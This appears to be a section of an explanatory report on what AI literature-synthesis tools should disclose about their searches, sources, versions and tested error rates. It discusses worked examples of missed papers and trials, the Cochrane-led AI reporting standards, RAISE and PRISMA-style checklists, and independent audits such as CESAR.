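When the vendor changes the model, a researcher's earlier checks become weaker evidence of its accuracy. She can still use them, but she should go back to sampling more claims until she can tell whether the old error rates still apply.

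## What should a tool disclose about its search and its sources?

A literature synthesis tool should show what it can search, which queries it ran, which papers it rejected and why, how much of each paper it read, and the passage behind each claim. Readers can use most of this information straight away. Model versions and tested error rates are more useful to an outside auditor, who can test the tool on behalf of thousands of users. The main standards for evidence reviews call for vendors to disclose some of this information, but they aren't binding on vendors.

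### Which disclosure exposes which failure?

| What the tool discloses | Failure it can expose | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the index and date of the last update | Whole kinds of source are missing, such as trial registries or last month's papers | Reader |
| Every query it ran | The search missed a synonym or stopped early | A reader who knows the field's vocabulary, or a librarian |
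| Papers it screened out, with reasons | It rejected relevant papers | Reader for a few papers, auditor for an error rate |
| Whether it read the abstract or the full text | The claim may lack limits or harms that only the full paper reports | Reader |
| The exact supporting passage | The source doesn't support the claim | Reader |
| Retraction status and date of the check | The finding may no longer be reliable | Reader |
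| Model, version and settings | A published evaluation tested a different version | Mostly an auditor |
| Tested error rates, with the verifier named | Users trust the tool too much or too little on average | Reader for a first estimate, auditor to confirm it |

Fabricated references aren't in the table because readers can already look up references in public indexes.

A supporting passage is most useful if the tool also gives its location in the paper and a few sentences on either side, where a limitation might appear. The tool should also disclose whether it had the passage before writing the sentence it supports or found it afterwards, as in OpenScholar's final step.

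A vendor that reports an error rate should name the verifier used to measure it, because the rate is hard to interpret otherwise. One verifier flagged 4% of 300 citations and another flagged 18% of the same citations, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 96% or 82% accuracy for the same output. The vendor should also report how often the verifier agreed with people, which version of the tool was tested and what kind of questions the test used.

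The test questions must also be new to the tool. Flemyng and Lenkewitz illustrate this in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* with two medical students. Ren scored 68% on the final exam without seeing it in advance. Kai scored 95% but had seen a leaked copy, so that score is very weak evidence of Kai's medical knowledge.

*Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, a tutorial for reviewers, warns that commercial review software may not even disclose that it relies on a large language model.

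### What current tools show

LeapSpace, a research assistant from the publisher Elsevier, discloses quite a lot about its search and its sources. According to Elsevier's *How deep is your deep research?*, its deep-research mode shows the plan, the smaller questions it searched for and how the search changed. Users can see whether a citation refers to a full text or an abstract record, read the excerpt, and open a feature that helps them judge whether the passage supports the statement. LeapSpace excludes retracted articles "where identified".

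The page also lists what the index contains as of October 2026: more than 25 million full texts, mostly published since 2000, and 107 million records from Scopus, Elsevier's database of abstracts. A reader can infer that the tool will usually have only the abstract of a paper from 1985. She can also see that Elsevier supplies about 13 million of the full texts, although the index covers more than 7,000 publishers. Elsevier says the ranking doesn't favour any publisher, but the tool may still have access to more of an Elsevier paper than of a competitor's.

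The page doesn't name the language model or give a tested error rate. A reader could use the page to investigate a particular claim, but not to estimate how many claims are wrong.

Other tools show parts of their searches. Tay reported in 2025 that Consensus's Deep Search listed how many searches it ran at each step and how many new eligible papers each step found. SciSpace's report had a methods section with its general queries and the number of papers it found by following citations backward and forward. Tay thought these disclosures might not impress a systematic reviewer. Elicit goes further in one respect by letting users export its screening decisions with the reasoning for each.

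Software for systematic reviewers tends to keep more detailed records. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* describes the company's AI screening and extraction tools as "fully traceable" and links to a catalogue of validation studies, some by outside groups. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but readers can at least look up the studies.

### A log that reveals missing papers

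Suppose the tool gives the sleep researcher a report that cites 31 papers and concludes that naps improve memory in older adults. Suppose it also provides this log.

| Log entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Index | Journal articles and preprints, updated 1 November 2026 |
| Trial registries | Not searched |
| Query 1: nap, memory, older adults | 212 papers |
| Query 2: napping, recall, aged | 61 further papers |
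| Citation chasing | None |
| Language of the 273 papers found | 233 English, 40 other |
| Language of the 31 papers kept | 31 English, 0 other |
| Text read | 12 full papers, 19 abstracts |

The language counts look suspicious. If language had made no difference to the screening, the tool would have kept four or five papers in other languages, and the chance of keeping none would be about one in 200. There may be an innocent explanation, such as that most of the 40 papers were studies of children, so she should check the reasons for rejecting them. If the tool wrote "unable to assess" beside 30 papers in Japanese and Chinese, she has found a body of literature missing from the report.

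*ARISMA*, a proposed set of guidelines for AI-assisted reviews (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), encourages reviewers to report the number of papers in each language before and after AI filtering. This comparison can't detect papers the search missed, so a tool that searched only in English could easily pass it.

Neither query includes "daytime sleep", which suggests another gap. The researcher can search PubMed for that phrase in a minute or two. She needs to know the field's vocabulary to notice the omission, so a newcomer might ask a librarian to check the queries.

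The line about trial registries may matter most. Researchers usually register a clinical trial before it starts, and some post their results in the registry without publishing a paper. *Use of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Platforms to Support Searches in Evidence Synthesis Studies* (Sousa‐Pinto, Bognanni and colleagues, 2026) shows how many trials a tool can miss this way. The team's earlier review of mometasone, a nasal spray for allergies, had included 32 trials. In November 2024 they queried Elicit, SciSpace and Scite to see how many of those trials the tools found.

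| How the trial was available | Trials in the review | Found with the AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Full paper with a DOI | 21 | 18 |
| Registry entry with results, but no paper | 9 | 0 |
| Conference abstract | 1 | 0 |
| Full paper without a DOI | 1 | 0 |

The tools did well at finding ordinary papers but found only 56% of all the trials. If the tools had logged that they didn't search any registries, readers would have had a warning about nine of the 14 missing trials.

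The missing trials made little difference to the main result. With eight trials instead of 17, the average improvement in nasal symptoms of seasonal allergies was 0.98 points instead of 0.95. But the researchers would have rated the certainty of that result as "high" instead of "moderate", leaving aside the risk that unpublished trials were missing. Readers can spot a gap like this in a log, but they can't tell from it how much the missing trials would change the conclusion.

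The same study suggests why the log should mention citation chasing. When the researchers asked Elicit only for trials, they found 11 of the 32. When they also asked it for systematic reviews and collected the reviews' references with a separate program, they found 18.

### What the standards require

In November 2025, four organisations that produce or set methods for evidence reviews published a joint position on AI. They were Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. In the statement, Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025) tell authors to declare any AI that "makes or suggests judgements", such as whether a study is eligible or what its results were. Authors should report:

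- the tool's name, version and date of use
- what they used it for
- evidence that it is suitable for that purpose
- its limitations
- any financial or other interest they have in it

Researchers should also share prompts and outputs where practical. They generally don't need to declare help with spelling or grammar, although a journal may have its own rules.

Under the statement, developers should also publish how the tool works, its terms of use, full reports of how they trained and tested it, and its strengths and limitations. The limitations should include possible biases, such as testing the tool only on English or open-access papers.

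All this is compulsory only for authors, though JBI's *Global evidence leaders mandate responsible AI use* makes it sound more widely binding. Authors who publish with the four organisations may use AI only if they can show that it won't compromise the review. The organisations can't compel developers, and Cochrane's *Setting the standards for responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* says more accurately that the statement "urges" them to cooperate. The statement also doesn't cover a researcher who uses a synthesis tool for a grant proposal or the introduction to an ordinary paper.

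#### The 2026 RAISE guidance

The joint statement supports a longer set of recommendations called RAISE, short for Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis. UBC Wiki's *PRISMA-S & AI (Artificial Intelligence)* dates the third version to 13 March 2026. Thomas and Hair's *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* describes the guidance as three papers, which cover recommendations for practice, building and evaluating tools, and choosing and using them.

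RAISE recommends that developers follow open-science practices, explain when their tool works best, disclose its limitations and their own interests, and keep monitoring it. These recommendations are also voluntary. RAISE may gain influence in the United States, since the National Academies' *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026) lists a presentation on it in a project to update standards for systematic reviews.

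RAISE lists questions for people choosing a tool. According to Flemyng and Lenkewitz, these include whether there is a record of the model version and prompts, where the test data came from, and whether performance can change over time. Cochrane's *Right tool, right job* gives reasons to reject a tool, such as output that users can't audit or claims that only the developer's own studies support. Cochrane's current advice for all tools built on language models is to "proceed with mitigations", which means checking the output by hand or testing the tool within the review.

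Even full disclosure wouldn't make a tool's synthesis acceptable as the conclusion of a systematic review. One of Thomas and Hair's slides is titled "Summarisation is not synthesis". According to Nested Knowledge's unofficial summary of RAISE, the guidance advises against using AI to summarise results across studies and recommends AI search only for scoping or to supplement a traditional search.

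*Rapid Exploratory Maps and their potential role in supporting evidence-to-policy dialogues* (2026) applies RAISE to quick, exploratory AI-made overviews of a body of research. If nobody has shown that an overview is accurate enough for making decisions, people can still use it to discuss where a full review would help, but they shouldn't present it as comprehensive. That seems a sensible rule for most AI literature syntheses.

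#### Reporting checklists

Most systematic reviewers report their methods using a checklist called PRISMA. *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews* (Holst, Moenck and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for reviews that use AI, called PRISMA-trAIce. Reviewers following it would report their full prompts, the proportion of AI output that people checked, and separate counts of the papers that AI and people excluded. These counts would let a reader see how much of the selection depended on the tool.

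The PRISMA name is misleading, however, because the group that oversees PRISMA does not endorse the checklist. In *PRISMA-trAIce* (August 2026), Moher, Page and colleagues wrote on its behalf that the checklist's developers had not followed the group's approval process and had given little information about how they chose the items. The group is preparing its own guidance on AI.

Moghaddam and Alipour's ARISMA, also from August 2026, combines a checklist with a list of tests that an AI tool should pass at each stage of a review. They refined it after consulting 21 researchers and information specialists. Sousa‐Pinto and colleagues developed a narrower checklist for reporting searches with AI platforms. Authors can ignore any of these unless a journal requires it.

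Authors who disclose AI use may say little about it. *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews with explicit AI disclosure* (Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 systematic reviews that had a dedicated AI statement and found that only two reported their prompts. However, 92% of the reviews used AI only for writing, where the prompts matter less, and the researchers collected the reviews in May 2025, before the joint statement.

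Rules for authors could still put some pressure on vendors. An author can't report a version number that the tool doesn't display, so a vendor that wants systematic reviewers as customers has a reason to display it. The rules would put much less pressure on vendors of general chatbots, whose customers mostly don't write systematic reviews.

### Trade secrets and publishers' licences

Tay understands why vendors want to protect the "secret sauce" in their search methods, but thinks they should weigh this against researchers' desire for transparency. Most of what a reader needs isn't very secret. The nap log lists what was done with one question without revealing how the tool's ranking model works. A competitor might learn something from thousands of such logs, but Consensus and SciSpace already show some of this information to every user.

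A general description of how a tool ranks papers is often sufficient too, even without the formula. For example, Elsevier says that LeapSpace ranks papers by relevance, with a small boost for recent ones.

Licences may be a harder problem, because a publisher could let a tool process a paper without letting it show the text to users. LeapSpace shows excerpts from full texts, and its collection includes papers licensed from other publishers, so at least some licences probably allow short excerpts. If a licence doesn't allow them, the tool could give the section and paragraph instead. A reader with access could then find the passage quickly, and one without access could ask a librarian.

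Readers may not be able to solve the problem by uploading the paper themselves. Moghaddam and Alipour advise against giving licensed full texts to an outside AI service unless the law, the contract and the institution's policy all allow it.

### Would anyone read the logs?

A complete log can be long. If a tool screens 500 papers, a researcher who spends ten seconds on each decision takes 83 minutes to read them all. But she rarely needs to. She can search the list for "daytime sleep" in seconds, or sort it by score and read the 20 papers that came closest to acceptance. A tool could show a summary as short as the nap log and offer the full log as a download.

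A more serious worry is that logs, like the links in the experiments on trust cues, could make people trust a report more without helping them judge it. A long list of searches might reassure a user even if she never reads it. Vendors also have a commercial reason to want more trust, while researchers benefit from it only if the tool deserves it. Elsevier reports that 84% of researchers use AI in their work but only 22% trust it, and its proposed answer is to give users evidence they can inspect.

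Those experiments didn't test search logs, so we can't infer from them how large this effect would be. Vendors could find out by planting errors in reports and comparing how many users catch with and without a log. A survey asking whether users like the log wouldn't measure this.

Tools should put the most important limits beside the conclusion instead of in a separate log. A note such as "The tool read only the abstracts of 19 of these 31 papers" takes a few seconds to read and gives the reader a reason to doubt any claim about side effects, for example, because abstracts often omit them.

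### Audits on behalf of users

An auditor can use the logs even if ordinary users don't. Checking 200 citations at five minutes each takes about 17 hours, which is too much for one researcher with one report. If a university library did it once for 1,000 users, the work would come to one minute per user.

Cochrane is running an independent study called CESAR that compares AI tools with the usual methods on about 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. Nested Knowledge says its tool and Laser AI were the two chosen from 48 submissions. The study will stop using a screening tool if it finds fewer than 80% of the eligible studies, or if the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for that percentage is below 95%. The grounds for stopping use of a data extraction tool include a major error rate above 3%.

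This standard is strict enough that Elicit would have failed it in Lau and Golder's test, where it kept 81 (70%) of the 115 eligible studies that reached its screening step. That test used the early 2025 version, though, and CESAR will test different tools under different conditions.

Passing a sensitivity test is weaker evidence than failing one. If a tool finds 18 of 20 eligible studies, its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a confidence interval of about 68% to 99%. CESAR would keep that tool, even though its true sensitivity could be well below 80%. Cochrane notes that reviewers don't yet agree on how good a tool has to be.

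Auditors need to test both the finished report and the steps that produced it. *Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews* argues for judging completed reviews instead of isolated tasks, while Thomas and Hair recommend evaluating each tool in a multi-stage process independently. Checking the claims in a finished synthesis shows how many are wrong. Auditors can use logs from each step to help determine whether the search, screening or writing caused the errors, which the vendor needs to know to fix them.

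Librarians can also run smaller audits, as Leon and Kudelka did when they compared AI searches with a librarian's. A library could run the known-papers test on each tool in several fields. Moghaddam and Alipour recommend repeating such tests whenever the model, its settings or the collection of papers changes, not only on a fixed schedule.

This works only if the vendor announces its changes. A version number on every report would let the sleep researcher check whether the library's audit covered the version she used. If the number is missing, she or her librarian can ask for it. Cochrane reports that many developers don't know what information reviewers need, and that some have published this information after Cochrane asked.
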